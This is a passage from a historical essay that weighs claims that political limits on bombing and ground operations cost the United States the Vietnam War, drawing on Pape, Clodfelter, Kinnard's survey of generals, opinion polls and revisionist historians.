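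The negative aims had changed as well. Johnson had feared bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war. Nixon had improved relations with both, and Clodfelter argues that they gave him a largely free hand against Hanoi because they wanted things from Washington, including diplomatic recognition for China, and an arms treaty and grain for the Soviet Union. Nixon also had no domestic program like the Great Society to protect. His main constraint in December was time, because the new Congress threatened to cut off war funding in January.

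By the time Nixon bombed North Vietnam in 1972, much of the risk that Johnson had refused to take was gone. China's decision to stay out that year is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done in 1965.

Clodfelter also doubts that knocking North Vietnam out of the war would have given Johnson what he wanted. In *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), his most recent account, he points out that in August 1967 the Viet Cong made up about 245,000 of the 300,000 communist troops in the South. He argues that many of the Viet Cong were fighting a corrupt government in Saigon and did not depend on Hanoi for supplies or direction. His evidence is much better on supplies than on direction, since a count of troops can't show who gave the orders. Johnson and his commanders believed that the Viet Cong could not keep going without the North.

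### A different kind of war

The political scientist Robert Pape compares the use of bombing in several wars. He uses "coercion" to mean what Schelling calls compellence. Bombing might coerce a government through punishment, by making civilians suffer or threatening to, or through denial, by making its military plan unworkable. Pape argues that only denial succeeds in conventional wars. A government fighting for something it values highly will put up with a lot of suffering, but it has less reason to continue an offensive that can no longer succeed.

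For Vietnam, the argument depends on how much the communist forces consumed. From 1965 to 1968 they fought mostly as guerrillas, and their battalions saw combat on about one day in thirty, usually at times they chose. The whole force needed about 380 tons of supplies a day, less than a single American infantry division needed, and found most of it in the South. Clodfelter puts the amount it needed from outside at 34 tons a day, which seven trucks could carry. McNamara put it at 15 tons.

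The next step in the argument resembles McNamara's 1967 testimony. Defense Department analysts expected that North Vietnam could still import 7,200 tons a day under unrestricted bombing and mining, more than it was importing by either Pape's figure (4,200) or Clodfelter's (5,700). The roads south also had spare capacity. The CIA estimated in 1967 that trucks used about a tenth of the capacity of Route 15, one of the main roads toward the South, and that bombing had reduced that capacity by at most a quarter.

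The 1972 invasion needed far more supplies, with tanks and heavy guns using several thousand tons of fuel and ammunition a day. An army in continuous battle can't wait for a late delivery as a guerrilla unit can. Linebacker I cut overland imports from 160,000 tons a month to 30,000, and the mines cut seaborne imports from 250,000 tons a month to almost nothing.

These figures show that bombing and mining could do more than McNamara's department had predicted. Thirty thousand tons a month is about 1,000 a day, or about a seventh of the 7,200 that the analysts had expected could still be imported. The officers who wanted to close Haiphong seem to have judged the effect on imports more accurately, although they did not have laser-guided bombs in 1967.

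But 1,000 tons a day would still have been about thirty times what the guerrillas needed from outside. By Harold Brown's 1967 estimate, air defence would have used all but about 2,000 tons a month, still roughly twice what the forces in the South required. A blockade as tight as 1972's would have hurt North Vietnam badly in 1965 and probably left its guns short of shells, but it would not have stopped the war in the South.

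The order of events in 1972 also supports Pape. On 8 May, when its army was advancing, Hanoi could have had a cease-fire in place and kept more territory than it held in the end, but it wasn't interested. It began to negotiate seriously in July, after the offensive had stalled, and settled in October after losing Quang Tri. This partly answers the argument that Hanoi signed only because Nixon asked for less than Johnson had, since Nixon's lower terms were on offer for months before Hanoi took them. Those terms may still have been necessary, since nothing suggests that Hanoi would have agreed to withdraw its troops.

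Pape considers other explanations and finds them weaker. The Soviet Union kept up its aid throughout 1972 and China increased its own in June, so neither seems to have forced Hanoi to settle. South Vietnamese troops held their ground, but at An Loc they were outnumbered about seven to one, and the general who retook Quang Tri said he could not have done it without American aircraft.

Much of that help came from bombing inside South Vietnam. At An Loc the attackers fired about 8,000 shells a day in April and fewer than 300 by early June. Shortages in the North can hardly explain most of the fall, because Haiphong had been mined less than a month earlier and the northern army still had an estimated two months of fuel at the end of June. Strikes on troops and supplies near the town are a more likely cause. Clodfelter thinks the bombing in the South mattered at least as much as the bombing of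 the North. He and Pape both quote Tran Van Tra, a communist commander in the South, who wrote that his troops were "no longer capable of fighting". Pape presents this as an effect of Linebacker II, but Clodfelter attributes it to nine months of bombing, which fits better because Tra's troops were in the South.

Johnson had put few limits on bombing in the South. If that bombing accounted for much of Nixon's success in 1972, then Nixon succeeded partly by doing what commanders had always been free to do, against an enemy who had seldom offered such good targets before.

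### Eight million tons

By Clodfelter's count, American aircraft dropped about 8 million tons of bombs between 1964 and 1973, somewhat more than Gao's total:

- South Vietnam: about 4 million tons
- Laos and Cambodia: about 3 million tons
- North Vietnam: about 1 million tons

The total shows that the United States did not hold back its firepower in general, since half of the bombs fell on South Vietnam, the country it was defending. People often cite it as proof that the military fought without restraint, but Sharp's complaint was about the North, which received only an eighth of the bombs. Even a large tonnage there could have been dropped under severe limits on targets. Linebacker II used less than a tenth of the tonnage dropped on the North in 1967, but at roughly three times that year's average daily rate and against targets that Johnson had mostly protected from B-52s.

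Tonnage is also a poor measure of military effect. According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam*, only 3 percent of the sorties flown in the South up to the end of 1966 supported troops who were fighting. Many others targeted places where commanders only suspected the enemy to be. Heavy bombing with few political limits did not win the war in the South, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting it to win elsewhere. The North was a different case, however, because it had ports, railways and a government to put pressure on.

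### The airmen's replies

Pape thinks Johnson had already tried what the airmen wanted when he approved strikes on most of the remaining targets in the late summer and autumn of 1967. By December American aircraft had destroyed most of the North's industry, but Hanoi did not change its policy. Pape says the attack took about twelve weeks, close to the eight to ten the Air Force had planned for, and he sees no evidence that the same attack would have worked better in 1965.

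That was already a weak test, because the port at Haiphong was open and Hanoi had had two years to prepare. The airmen can also point out that B-52s stayed away from Hanoi, and that in early 1965 the Air Force had asked for an attack of sixteen to twenty-eight days. Clodfelter, who agrees with Pape about most of the war, writes that Johnson never let his commanders carry out the coordinated series of heavy attacks they wanted.

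Freedom Train may also support the airmen's argument. In April 1972 the enemy was already fighting a conventional war, and gradual bombing failed. A month later, much heavier bombing began to work against the same offensive. Pape says this was because Linebacker I attacked supplies, while Freedom Train relied on threats. An airman could just as well say it was because the bombing was no longer gradual. The comparison can't settle the question, because both things changed at once and Freedom Train lasted only about a month, while Hanoi was winning.

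Thompson makes the best case that the technology of 1972 was not essential. He calls the limits "extraordinarily restrictive and self-defeating", and argues that B-52s, which could bomb by radar at night and through cloud, could have done far more damage from the start. The bombers were available in 1965, so the lack of laser-guided bombs and the bad weather do not rule out a Linebacker II in that year. Hanoi was also much less well defended then, so losses would probably have been lower than the fifteen B-52s lost in December 1972. But Thompson writes that the political and military situation had become more favourable by the end, and he describes the effect of the 1972 campaigns as "tardy and temporary".

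Some commanders' statements at the time fit badly with what they wrote later. Sharp supported a short, heavy attack in 1965, but that spring he also expected limited raids on supply routes to succeed. General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force in 1967, also later said that bombing could have won. But he told senators that summer that his forces were operating at about maximum effort, and that extra aircraft would not significantly increase the disruption of supplies going south. His forces were bombing under Johnson's rules, so his testimony doesn't rule out a better result with better targets, but it does suggest that the quantity of bombing was not the main problem.

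### How much the comparison can prove

Between 1965 and 1972 the limits on bombing changed, but so did the enemy's way of fighting, American aims, relations with China and the Soviet Union, and the available weapons. Clodfelter's dissertation adds the weather, since Hanoi attacked just before the best flying season. With one war and so many changes, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that lifting the limits produced the agreement, or that Pape is right. Clodfelter cautiously concludes that Vietnam offers no formula for using air power.

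The supply figures and the timing of Hanoi's concessions are better evidence than the comparison itself. They are strong evidence against one version of Sharp's claim, that bombing in 1965 could have cut off the supplies needed for the war in the South. They are weaker evidence against the other version, that a sudden attack would have frightened Hanoi into giving up. In 1965 Hanoi's leaders had not yet lost hundreds of thousands of people in the war, and a government may be easier to frighten before such losses than after them.

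There are reasons to doubt that such bombing would have won the war in 1965. Hanoi kept fighting after the United States mined its ports in 1972, and it was prepared to lose at least 600,000 people during the war. After Linebacker II, the Air Force's own survey found that civilian morale had fallen but found no sign that the leadership was losing control. This evidence is not conclusive, because Hanoi never had to decide how to respond to such a campaign in 1965. Clodfelter noted in 1987 that American historians could not see the records of the Politburo, the party leadership that would have made that decision.

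Even if bombing had shocked Hanoi into promising in 1965 to stop supporting the Viet Cong, Johnson would still have needed a government in Saigon that could survive. The government there had changed seven times in 1964.

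## How the complaint became a common belief, 1969–1984

In late 1969 Westmoreland, by then back from Vietnam, told Congress that the war would be over or nearly over if the bombing of the North had continued. Soon afterwards, Time's essay *The Army and Viet Nam* reported that many officers privately agreed with him, though few said so in public. In Time's view, a "stab-in-the-back, or Versailles, complex" was developing in the Army, a comparison with the German generals who blamed politicians and civilians for their defeat in the First World War.

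The officers' complaints went well beyond the bombing of the North. Some said that Washington had ignored proposals to send up to 750,000 troops. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, reportedly believed that no real victory was possible while enemy troops could escape into Laos and Cambodia. Many officers also thought reporters had turned the public against the war. One officer told Time that Americans would have supported a short war but not a long one. Admiral Joy had said something similar about Korea. On this view, Johnson was to blame for losing both the war and public support because of his gradualism.

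Time thought most of these claims "highly questionable". Its best point was that the military had been slow to argue for an all-out effort and should have warned Johnson in 1965 how hard a guerrilla war would be. The chiefs had their 94-target plan by then, but McMaster's later research found that they pressed it weakly, which supports Time's criticism.

Nixon brought the idea of defeat from within to a much larger audience. On 3 November 1969, he said on television, "North Vietnam cannot defeat or humiliate the United States. Only Americans can do that." Lawrence (2018), in *Revisionism as a Substitute for Victory*, treats this as an early hint that victory was still possible. But Nixon was defending his own gradual withdrawal, and that line did not mention the bombing limits. According to American Heritage (2026), a 1971 survey of soldiers on their way to Vietnam found that 47 percent thought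 the war was a mistake and another 40 percent thought America was not fighting hard enough to win.

### What the generals told Kinnard

Douglas Kinnard was an Army brigadier general who served twice in Vietnam, retired in 1970 and became a political scientist. In September 1974 he mailed an anonymous questionnaire of 60 items to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About 110 of them (64 percent) replied, and he published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). The main answers, from accounts of the book by Frank Jones of the Army War College and Old Hickory's Weblog's *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007), were:

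| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American objectives | Not as clear as they might have been, or "rather fuzzy" | 68% |
| Goals before 1969 | Not achievable | 51% |
| Search and destroy (large units hunting enemy troops) | Unsound, or sound only at first | 58% |
| The enemy's will and determination | Not sufficiently considered | 56% |
| Counts of enemy dead | Often inflated | 61% |
| The end of the Army's role | Handled about right | 64% |

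Kinnard also asked whether the results had been worth the effort. A quarter of the generals said the United States should never have gone beyond sending advisers, and another 28 percent said the war was not worth the effort. Only 14 percent said simply that it was, while another 25 percent said it was but that the effort should have been greater.

History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* argues that these answers "give the lie" to the idea that civilians, reporters and protesters kept the military from winning. Several of the answers fit the tied-hands argument badly. Search and destroy was the Army's own method, used in the South, where Johnson had set few limits on firepower, so a general who called it unsound was criticising the strategy rather than the restrictions. The generals who thought Washington had underrated the enemy's will were describing a problem that bombing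 more targets might not have changed.

But the survey doesn't refute the tied-hands argument either. Generals who called the objectives unclear were also criticizing Washington, though not for giving clear orders and then forbidding the means to carry them out. The 51 percent who called the goals unachievable may have meant under any conditions, or only under the limits. Old Hickory's Weblog, which is hostile to the tied-hands argument, suggests that some meant civilians had given them an impossible task. The published result closest to the argument is that 25 percent wanted a greater effort, but they could have meant more troops or a reserve call-up rather than freer bombing. Kinnard also surveyed only Army generals, so his sample excluded the airmen and admirals who had complained most about the bombing limits.

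The generals agreed much more about the press. Thirty-eight percent called newspaper coverage irresponsible and disruptive overall, and another 51 percent called it uneven, with many irresponsible reports. One senior general wrote that the enemy could not have waged better psychological warfare against American policy.

Their answers about the South Vietnamese army are a reason to be cautious about all their judgments of what could have been won. In late 1974, 8 percent called it a very acceptable fighting force, and 57 percent called it adequate and gave it a better than even chance of holding out. The army collapsed the following spring. Many of these men had worked alongside it, and they knew far less about the leadership in Hanoi.

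Kinnard had expected to find a common military outlook, but his obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), quotes him as saying that the generals who managed the war did not seem to have one. Harry Summers, an Army colonel who wrote an influential book on the war, also saw differences among officers. He wrote in The Wilson Quarterly (1983) that few Army officers who had served in Vietnam believed that the New Left and the news media had lost the war by breaking the national will. He thought older officers tended to blame McNamara, while younger ones tended to blame their own senior generals, notably Westmoreland.

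### Congress as a second culprit

As South Vietnam collapsed in early 1975, Kissinger began to blame Congress. He argued that the 1973 agreement had left the South able to survive, but that Congress then refused the aid it needed. In South Vietnam's last weeks, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for emergency aid. *The Vietnam War in American Culture* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, argues that this aid could only have delayed the communist victory, but that the request contributed to a story that the soldiers had won the war and Congress had lost the peace.

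People often combine the tied-hands argument with the claim that Congress threw away a victory, although the two conflict. If the United States had secured the South by January 1973, Johnson's bombing limits had made the war longer and more costly but had not lost it. If the limits did lose the war, Congress had no victory to throw away. Anyone who accepts the stronger versions has to choose whether to blame Johnson or Congress for the defeat. Someone could hold a weaker version of both, in which Johnson's limits used up the public's patience and left none for 1975.

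Lawrence finds that neither explanation took deep root in the 1970s outside small groups. Most Americans preferred not to discuss the war.

### The veterans' survey and Reagan

In 1980 the polling firm Louis Harris and Associates surveyed attitudes toward Vietnam veterans for the Veterans Administration (Stellman, Stellman and Sommer, 1988). The most often quoted result comes from James Webb, a novelist who had led a Marine platoon in Vietnam and later held senior posts under Reagan. Webb reports in *Vietnam Vets Didn’t Kill Babies, and They Aren’t Suicidal* (1986) that 72 percent of those who had served agreed strongly that political leaders in Washington "would not let them win", and that 91 percent were glad to have served their country.

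This is strong evidence that the complaint had spread far beyond senior officers, but weaker evidence of what the veterans thought had gone wrong. The interviewers read out an explanation and asked whether people agreed, which usually produces more agreement than an open question does. The statement also presupposed that the troops could have won. A veteran might have agreed because of the bombing limits, the sanctuaries in Cambodia, the withdrawal under Nixon or a general feeling that nobody in Washington had a plan.

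Vietnam Veterans Against the War had already disputed Webb's use of the survey. In an earlier magazine article, he had written that two out of three veterans would serve again even knowing how the war ended. The group's *Viet' Vets Situation Misstated In Media* objected that about 35 percent had said they would refuse to serve in another such war, and that this did not mean the others had promised to go. The group's article does not mention the question about political leaders.

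Ronald Reagan took up the veterans' complaint in his 1980 presidential campaign. He told a veterans' audience that the war had been "a noble cause" and promised that Americans would never again ask young men to die in "a war our government is afraid to let them win". As president, in February 1981, he presented the Medal of Honor to Roy Benavidez, an Army sergeant, and said that American troops had come home without a victory not because the enemy had defeated them but because they had been "denied permission to win". George H. W. Bush made a similar promise before the Gulf War of 1991.

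In his two statements, Reagan made two of the four claims of the tied-hands argument: that the restrictions were severe and that the troops would otherwise have won. His promise implied a third, the general rule that leaders should not hold back once a war has begun. He did not address the fourth, which concerns the risk of a wider war. Johnson's government had feared one, mostly because of China, and Reagan portrayed that fear as a failure of nerve without considering whether it was justified. He also named no target or operation, so the claim could appeal equally to an admiral who had wanted to mine Haiphong and a soldier who had wanted to cross into Laos.

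Reagan took an existing grievance and made it a president's account of the war. The Harris survey dates from the same year as his campaign speech, and Cahill's *Fighting the Vietnam Syndrome* (2008) traces the building of a conservative veterans' politics back to 1966. Hollywood repeated the grievance in the first Rambo film, released in 1982, in which the hero, a Vietnam veteran, shouts that "somebody wouldn't let us win".

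The best measurement of public opinion is a Los Angeles Times telephone poll of 2,446 people in April 1985. *Most Americans Would Have Quit Vietnam Sooner* reports that 56 percent thought America could have won if commanders had been free to fight "as forcefully as they wished". The figure was 70 percent among people aged 30 to 44, many of whom had been of draft age during the war, and 41 percent among those under 30.

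In the same poll, 61 percent called sending troops a mistake, and 53 percent rejected Reagan's phrase "noble cause". At least 17 percent therefore thought both that the war was a mistake and that the military could have won it. More people accepted Reagan's explanation for the defeat than his case for fighting the war. Lawrence may be right that the 56 percent who thought the military could have won are a sign of an important shift in opinion, but he also notes that pollsters have rarely asked whether the United States could have won. Without an earlier poll using the same question, nobody can say how large the shift was or whether Reagan caused it.

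### Whether the belief is a legend

The historian Jeffrey Kimball gave the sceptics' view its best-known name in *The Stab-in-the-Back Legend and the Vietnam War* (1988), which argued that the defeat had produced a myth of betrayal like Germany's after 1918. Paul von Hindenburg, Erich Ludendorff and other senior German officers had claimed that socialists, malingerers and defeatists at home betrayed an unbeaten army. According to Bracing Views' *Beware of Stab-in-the-Back Myths*, the officers' memoirs protected their reputations, and the nationalist right took up the story, which consoled former soldiers, including Adolf Hitler.

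In both the American and German stories, the army is undefeated in the field, the cause of the defeat lies at home, the commanders escape most of the blame, and politicians who had no part in the decisions later find the story useful. *Pride, Patriotism, & the Gulf War Redemption* (Mendible, 2015) explains that such stories appeal to people as a defence against shame. They let a defeated nation keep thinking well of itself and draw attention away from its leaders' misjudgments.

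The comparison is weak on its main point, though. Hindenburg and Ludendorff had great power over German policy by 1918, and Ludendorff demanded an armistice that September because his army was losing. Sharp and Wheeler, by contrast, were under orders not to bomb most of what they wanted to bomb, and the orders survive. The German legend also blamed traitors, by which many who told it meant Jews, while most American versions accuse an elected president and his defense secretary of running a war badly, an ordinary criticism for citizens to make of a government. The general who compared reporters to enemy propagandists came much closer to the German version.

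"Unbeaten in the field" also describes the American army in 1973 more fairly than the German army in 1918. But it proves less than people hope, because the United States was fighting for a South Vietnam that could survive, and an army can win most of its battles without achieving that.

Shame also cannot explain where the American argument came from, because the argument began before the defeat. By early 1965 the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb their 94 targets, and in 1967 Sharp asked to close Haiphong. They gave reasons that other people could check, about missile sites, ports and tons of supplies. The fall in imports in 1972 showed that some of those reasons were good. People who argue like this may be wrong about 1965, and the supply figures suggest that they largely are, but they are making a historical argument that evidence can count against.

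The word "legend" better suits the version in Reagan's speeches and the Rambo films, which leaves out how the war would have been won and what might have been lost in the attempt. Even there, the label mostly describes the belief's appeal. A comforting belief can be true, and whether this one is true has to be judged on evidence from the war itself. Time made a similar point in 1969 when it compared the officers' belief in betrayal with the antiwar belief that a "military-industrial complex" had led the country into a hopeless war, and thought neither fitted the facts.

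### Later opinion

Since 1985 pollsters have mostly asked whether the United States should have fought in Vietnam at all. Gallup's *Americans Look Back at Vietnam War* (2000) and CBS News' *U.S. Still Divided On Vietnam* are part of long series, and Lawrence adds earlier and later figures. Emerson College Polling repeated the CBS question in April 2025, for the fiftieth anniversary of the fall of Saigon.

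| Year | Sending troops was a mistake (Gallup) | Should have stayed out (CBS; Emerson in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | – | 73% |
| 1990 | 74% | – |
| 2000 | 69% | 60% |
| 2013 | 57% | – |
| 2018 | – | 51% |
| 2025 | – | 62% |

Disapproval of the war fell slowly for about thirty years, partly because of younger people. In 2013, 53 percent of those under 30 told Gallup that the war was not a mistake. The rise in 2025 may not be real, since Emerson used text messages and an online panel and reported no undecided answers to this question, which would raise the percentages for both other answers.

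Emerson also interviewed 250 Vietnam veterans. Forty-six percent thought the war unjustified and 41 percent thought it justified, while a majority said the country should have stayed out. These answers are compatible with the 1980 Harris result, because a veteran can believe both that Washington would not let him win and that it should never have sent him.

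## The case for a winnable ground war and the historians' replies

Many who think the United States could have won in Vietnam emphasize the ground war more than the bombing. Johnson left his commanders mostly free to fight as they chose inside South Vietnam, but he kept American ground troops out of Laos, Cambodia and North Vietnam. Communist units could therefore attack in the South, cross a border to recover, and come back.

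Historians use "orthodox" for the common view that the intervention was a mistake and the war was unwinnable. In *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*, Kort (2017) surveys the orthodox and revisionist arguments and sympathises with the revisionists. He finds that they largely agree on what was wrong with the bombing but not on what was wrong with the ground war.

### Cutting the Ho Chi Minh Trail

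The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of roads and paths from North Vietnam to the South, mostly in Laos. During 1964 Hanoi improved the trail and sent regular army units as well as weapons down it. The military historian Dale Andrade counts 160 communist main-force units (large formations of full-time soldiers) in or near the South by December 1965, 55 of them North Vietnamese.

Westmoreland responded with search and destroy, a strategy of attrition. His troops were supposed to kill enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them. They failed even in 1968, when the communists came into the open to attack the cities. Rosen cites a government count of 291,000 communist losses and 298,000 replacements that year. This supports the revisionists' starting point, that killing alone could not end the war while men and supplies kept arriving.

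Westmoreland wanted to block the trail in Laos, and his staff drafted a plan, code-named El Paso, to do it with a corps. In their joint report on the war in 1968, he and Admiral Sharp wrote that the ban on attacking bases across the borders had made it impossible to destroy the enemy's main forces in the traditional way. The political scientist Christopher Gacek likewise calls search and destroy a "residual strategy", the one left to the Army once Washington had ruled out Laos and Cambodia. But General Bruce Palmer, Westmoreland's deputy, said that search and destroy was Westmoreland's own idea and that nobody in Washington had imposed it.

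Some Vietnamese sources support Westmoreland. The North Vietnamese army's official history says the border bases were of "decisive importance" to its victory. Bui Tin, a colonel who accepted the Saigon government's surrender in 1975 and later broke with the party, told the Wall Street Journal in 1995 that Hanoi could not have won if Johnson had let Westmoreland block the trail. But Bui Tin was a staff officer giving his opinion thirty years later. The official history is better evidence, because the army had no reason to flatter American generals, but it shows only that the bases mattered, not that American troops could have kept them closed.

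Harry Summers made the fullest case for closing the border. In *On Strategy* (1982), he argued that Americans had misunderstood the kind of war they were fighting. He saw the guerrillas as a "tactical screen" for a conventional invasion by North Vietnam, so chasing them did not address the source of the war. He would have used American, South Korean and South Vietnamese troops to hold a line along the 17th parallel, the boundary between the two Vietnams, and across Laos to Thailand. Ships and aircraft would have closed the sea routes, and the threat of a landing on the northern coast would have kept part of Hanoi's army at home. Summers also argued that an army can safely stay on the defensive only if time favors it, and that time did not favor the United States in Vietnam.

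### Where the revisionists disagree

Andrew Krepinevich, another Army officer, argued nearly the opposite in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986). He thought the Army failed because it fought a conventional war when the main danger was a guerrilla movement that drew support from peasants' grievances. In his view, the Army should have protected villages and broken up the guerrillas' political organisation, and most of that work lay inside South Vietnam, where there were few political restrictions.

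Lewis Sorley, a Vietnam veteran, also blames Westmoreland, but he thinks the Army corrected the mistake. *A Better War* (1999) argues that General Abrams, who took over in mid-1968, replaced search and destroy with "clear and hold". Small patrols repeatedly returned to the same populated areas, and troops searched for supplies that communist units hid before an attack. Kort (2017), in *The Vietnamization of the War*, reports that allied forces seized almost 3,000 of these caches in 1969, 50% more than in 1968, containing 1,855 tons of ammunition. This averaged about five tons a day, a serious loss for an army that had needed only 15 to 34 tons a day from outside in the mid-1960s. William Colby, who ran the programme to secure the countryside, believed that by 1972 the war inside South Vietnam "had been won". He and Sorley blame the final defeat on Washington's failure to support Saigon after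 1973.

Other revisionists doubt parts of this. General Phillip Davidson, Westmoreland's former intelligence chief, says that Hanoi went back to small-unit warfare after its losses in 1968 and that Abrams had to follow. Andrade regards some of Abrams's large operations as search and destroy under another name. Davidson also thought that South Vietnam in 1972 still had many of its old faults and depended too much on the United States.

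Mark Moyar thinks the worst mistake came before any American combat troops arrived. In *Triumph Forsaken* (2006), he argues that South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, was beating the insurgency until his own generals, with American encouragement, overthrew and killed him in November 1963. Moyar relies partly on communist histories of two coastal regions, which suggest that some of Diem's "strategic hamlets" (fortified villages) held out until mid-1964.

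| Author | Main mistake | Did avoiding it require lifting a political restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Westmoreland | Leaving enemy bases across the borders alone | Yes |
| Summers | Chasing guerrillas instead of sealing off the South | Yes |
| Krepinevich | Fighting guerrillas with conventional methods | No |
| Sorley | Attrition until 1968; too little support for Saigon after 1973 | Mostly no |
| Moyar, on Diem | Encouraging the 1963 coup | No |

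These books are often cited together as proof that the war was winnable, though only Westmoreland's and Summers's depend on the argument that political restrictions kept the military from winning. Sorley's account counts against that argument. Abrams had fewer troops each year, and in July 1969 Washington ordered him to keep American casualties to a minimum. If he was winning under those conditions, political limits did not make victory impossible, although Nixon lifted one of them in 1970 by sending troops into Cambodia.

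Some revisionists could still be right despite the disagreement. Walton (1998), in *Victory Denied*, argues that there were "numerous roads to victory" and that Washington took none of them. He reasons that the United States had an enormous material advantage and could choose when, where and how to fight. Two different plans could both have worked, but Summers and Krepinevich also disagree about the facts. Summers thinks the main threat came from the North's army, while Krepinevich thinks it came from the villages. A plan based on the wrong diagnosis would probably have failed even with more freedom of action.

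### What a line across Laos would have taken

A barrier from the sea to Thailand would have run for well over a hundred miles, much of it through mountains and jungle. Caverley (2009), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, mentions an Army request for four more divisions to block movement from the North. An American infantry division needed more than 380 tons of supplies a day, so four would have needed more than 1,500 tons, with one poor road, Route 9, running west into Laos. The United States would have had to move all this to stop a far smaller flow of supplies, although the barrier would also have stopped soldiers, who were harder for Hanoi to replace than rice.

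Finding the troops would have been just as hard. Rosen puts American strength at its peak at about 100 maneuver battalions (infantry and armour), many of which were guarding bases. At nine or ten battalions to a division, four divisions would have taken more than a third of the total. The alternative was to call up the reserves, which Johnson refused to do. Summers could answer that the battalions would have done more good on the border than searching the jungle. That depends on whether South Vietnamese troops could have defeated the Viet Cong units already in the South, and in 1965 the South Vietnamese were losing.

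A line in Laos would also have missed a major supply route. From 1965 until a coup removed him in 1970, Cambodia's ruler, Norodom Sihanouk, let Hanoi land supplies at the port of Sihanoukville for its forces in the southern part of South Vietnam. Closing the port earlier would have meant blockading or attacking an officially neutral country, which was again a political decision as well as a military one.

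Like Westmoreland, Secretary of Defense McNamara wanted to block the routes south, but he tried a cheaper approach that he hoped would rely mostly on equipment. In September 1966 he approved a barrier of sensors, mines and obstacles to stop infiltration, estimated to cost $1 billion to build and $800 million a year to run. Sharp called it an inefficient use of resources, and the Joint Chiefs generally agreed.

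Two later operations give some idea of what crossing the borders could achieve. When American and South Vietnamese troops entered Cambodia in 1970, they captured 14 million pounds of rice and as much small-arms ammunition as the communists used in a year. Davidson cites estimates that the operation set back Hanoi's offensive plans by at least a year. But Nixon had limited the advance to about 20 miles, and the main North Vietnamese units got away. Even Sorley calls the operation's effect "ephemeral" in the long run. In 1971 South Vietnamese troops entered Laos without American ground forces, took heavy losses, and retreated within two months.

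Dave Richard Palmer, an Army officer and historian, thinks both moves should have come in 1966 and 1967. They might well have hurt Hanoi more then, because American troops would have taken part and the trail was less well defended. But a raid destroys only what is there at the time, and closing the border would have required troops to stay for as long as Hanoi was willing to try again. Summers wanted to close the border because time favoured Hanoi, but his plan would have kept American divisions in Laos for an unknown number of years.

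### What China would have done

Kort accepts that Johnson had good reason to worry about China after Korea. From the 1990s, historians could use Chinese documents and memoirs to investigate whether Johnson had overestimated the danger.

According to the historian Chen Jian, more than 320,000 Chinese troops served in North Vietnam between June 1965 and March 1968, with about 170,000 there at the peak in 1967. They were mostly engineers, railway troops and anti-aircraft gunners. They rebuilt what American aircraft bombed and freed North Vietnamese soldiers to go south. China had already entered the war in a limited way, but it kept its infantry out.

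In June 1965 Chinese leaders told Hanoi what they would do if the war grew:

- If the Americans fought in the South and only bombed the North, the Vietnamese would do their own fighting, with Chinese aid.
- If American air and naval forces supported a South Vietnamese invasion of the North, China would send air and naval forces.
- If American ground troops invaded the North, China would provide ground troops as a reserve and use them when necessary.

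Beijing also tried to warn Washington. In April 1965 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, gave Pakistan's president a message for Johnson, but Johnson had postponed the Pakistani president's visit. At the end of May the Chinese foreign minister repeated the message to a British diplomat, who passed it on. The message was that China would not start a war with the United States but was ready for one, and that if the Americans bombed China, the war would have no limits.

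Moyar thinks the risk of Chinese intervention was low. He cites an interview Mao Zedong gave the American journalist Edgar Snow, published in February 1965, in which Mao indicated that China would fight only if the United States attacked China itself. Walton writes that ignoring the danger would have been irresponsible, but that Johnson's advisers "trapped themselves" by exaggerating it. Chen's own research gives them some support. He found that in July 1965 China declined to send the pilots Hanoi had been expecting. China might also have refused to send infantry.

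But Mao was speaking to a foreign journalist whose readers included American officials, and he had reasons to sound peaceful. The June promise came later, was made in private and was more specific. Breaking it would have damaged China's standing with an ally when Beijing was competing with Moscow for leadership of the communist world. American officials also remembered that China had warned them in 1950 before it entered the Korean War, and that they had not believed the warning.

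The documents support the revisionists' view of bombing, since they suggest that heavier attacks on the North probably would not have brought Chinese ground troops into the war. But they also suggest that an American invasion of the North would have been very dangerous, which supports Johnson. The risk of Summers's line falls somewhere between the two, because the June promise concerned attacks on North Vietnam and not a move into southern Laos. Kort similarly says that the case for low risk is strongest for bombing alone.

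### Whether Saigon could have survived

Orthodox historians generally doubt that any operation could have made up for the weakness of the South Vietnamese state. In his opening chapter, *The Vietnam War in History*, Kort quotes two widely used textbooks on this point. George Herring writes that the American effort "probably was doomed from the start" because it tried to preserve a flawed social order that could not become stable without revolutionary change. George Moss says flatly that South Vietnam could never have become a viable state.

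They can draw plenty of evidence from the record after Diem's death. By mid-1965 South Vietnam was on its ninth government in less than two years. McNamara reported in March 1964 that the new rulers had replaced 35 of the 41 province chiefs and that political control from Saigon down to the hamlets had disappeared after the coup.

Moyar uses the same report to argue the opposite, reasoning that if control disappeared after the coup, some must have existed before it, so the chaos of 1964 cannot show that South Vietnam was hopeless from the beginning. He is probably right that the coup made things much worse, but that doesn't mean Diem would have lasted. His generals had turned against him, and Hanoi was sending more men south while he was in power.

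Later events are the best test available. South Vietnam survived the 1972 invasion with American air support and collapsed in 1975 without it, so it never showed that it could survive alone. Revisionists reply that South Korea didn't have to survive alone either, because American troops stayed there after 1953. The comparison is fair, but it changes the claim, because winning in Vietnam would then have meant a commitment lasting decades, which few of Johnson's critics were asking for in 1965.

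Lawrence writes that younger scholars with access to new sources keep confirming that no American decision would have brought victory "at a sensible cost". He allows that an open-ended occupation of the South or the total destruction of the North might have changed the outcome, but considers both absurd. His position is easier to defend than Moss's because it doesn't require showing that victory was impossible, but it does depend on a judgment about how much South Vietnam was worth. Michael Lind and other revisionists put that value higher because they think a defeat there would have damaged American credibility throughout the Cold War.

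### How the Army fought inside the limits

Krepinevich argues that the Army's habits, formed in the Second World War and in planning to fight the Soviet Union, led it to rely on heavy firepower. The shells and bombs, he says, turned villagers against the government the Army was meant to protect. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who blames Washington, because it concerns the part of the war that Washington restricted least.

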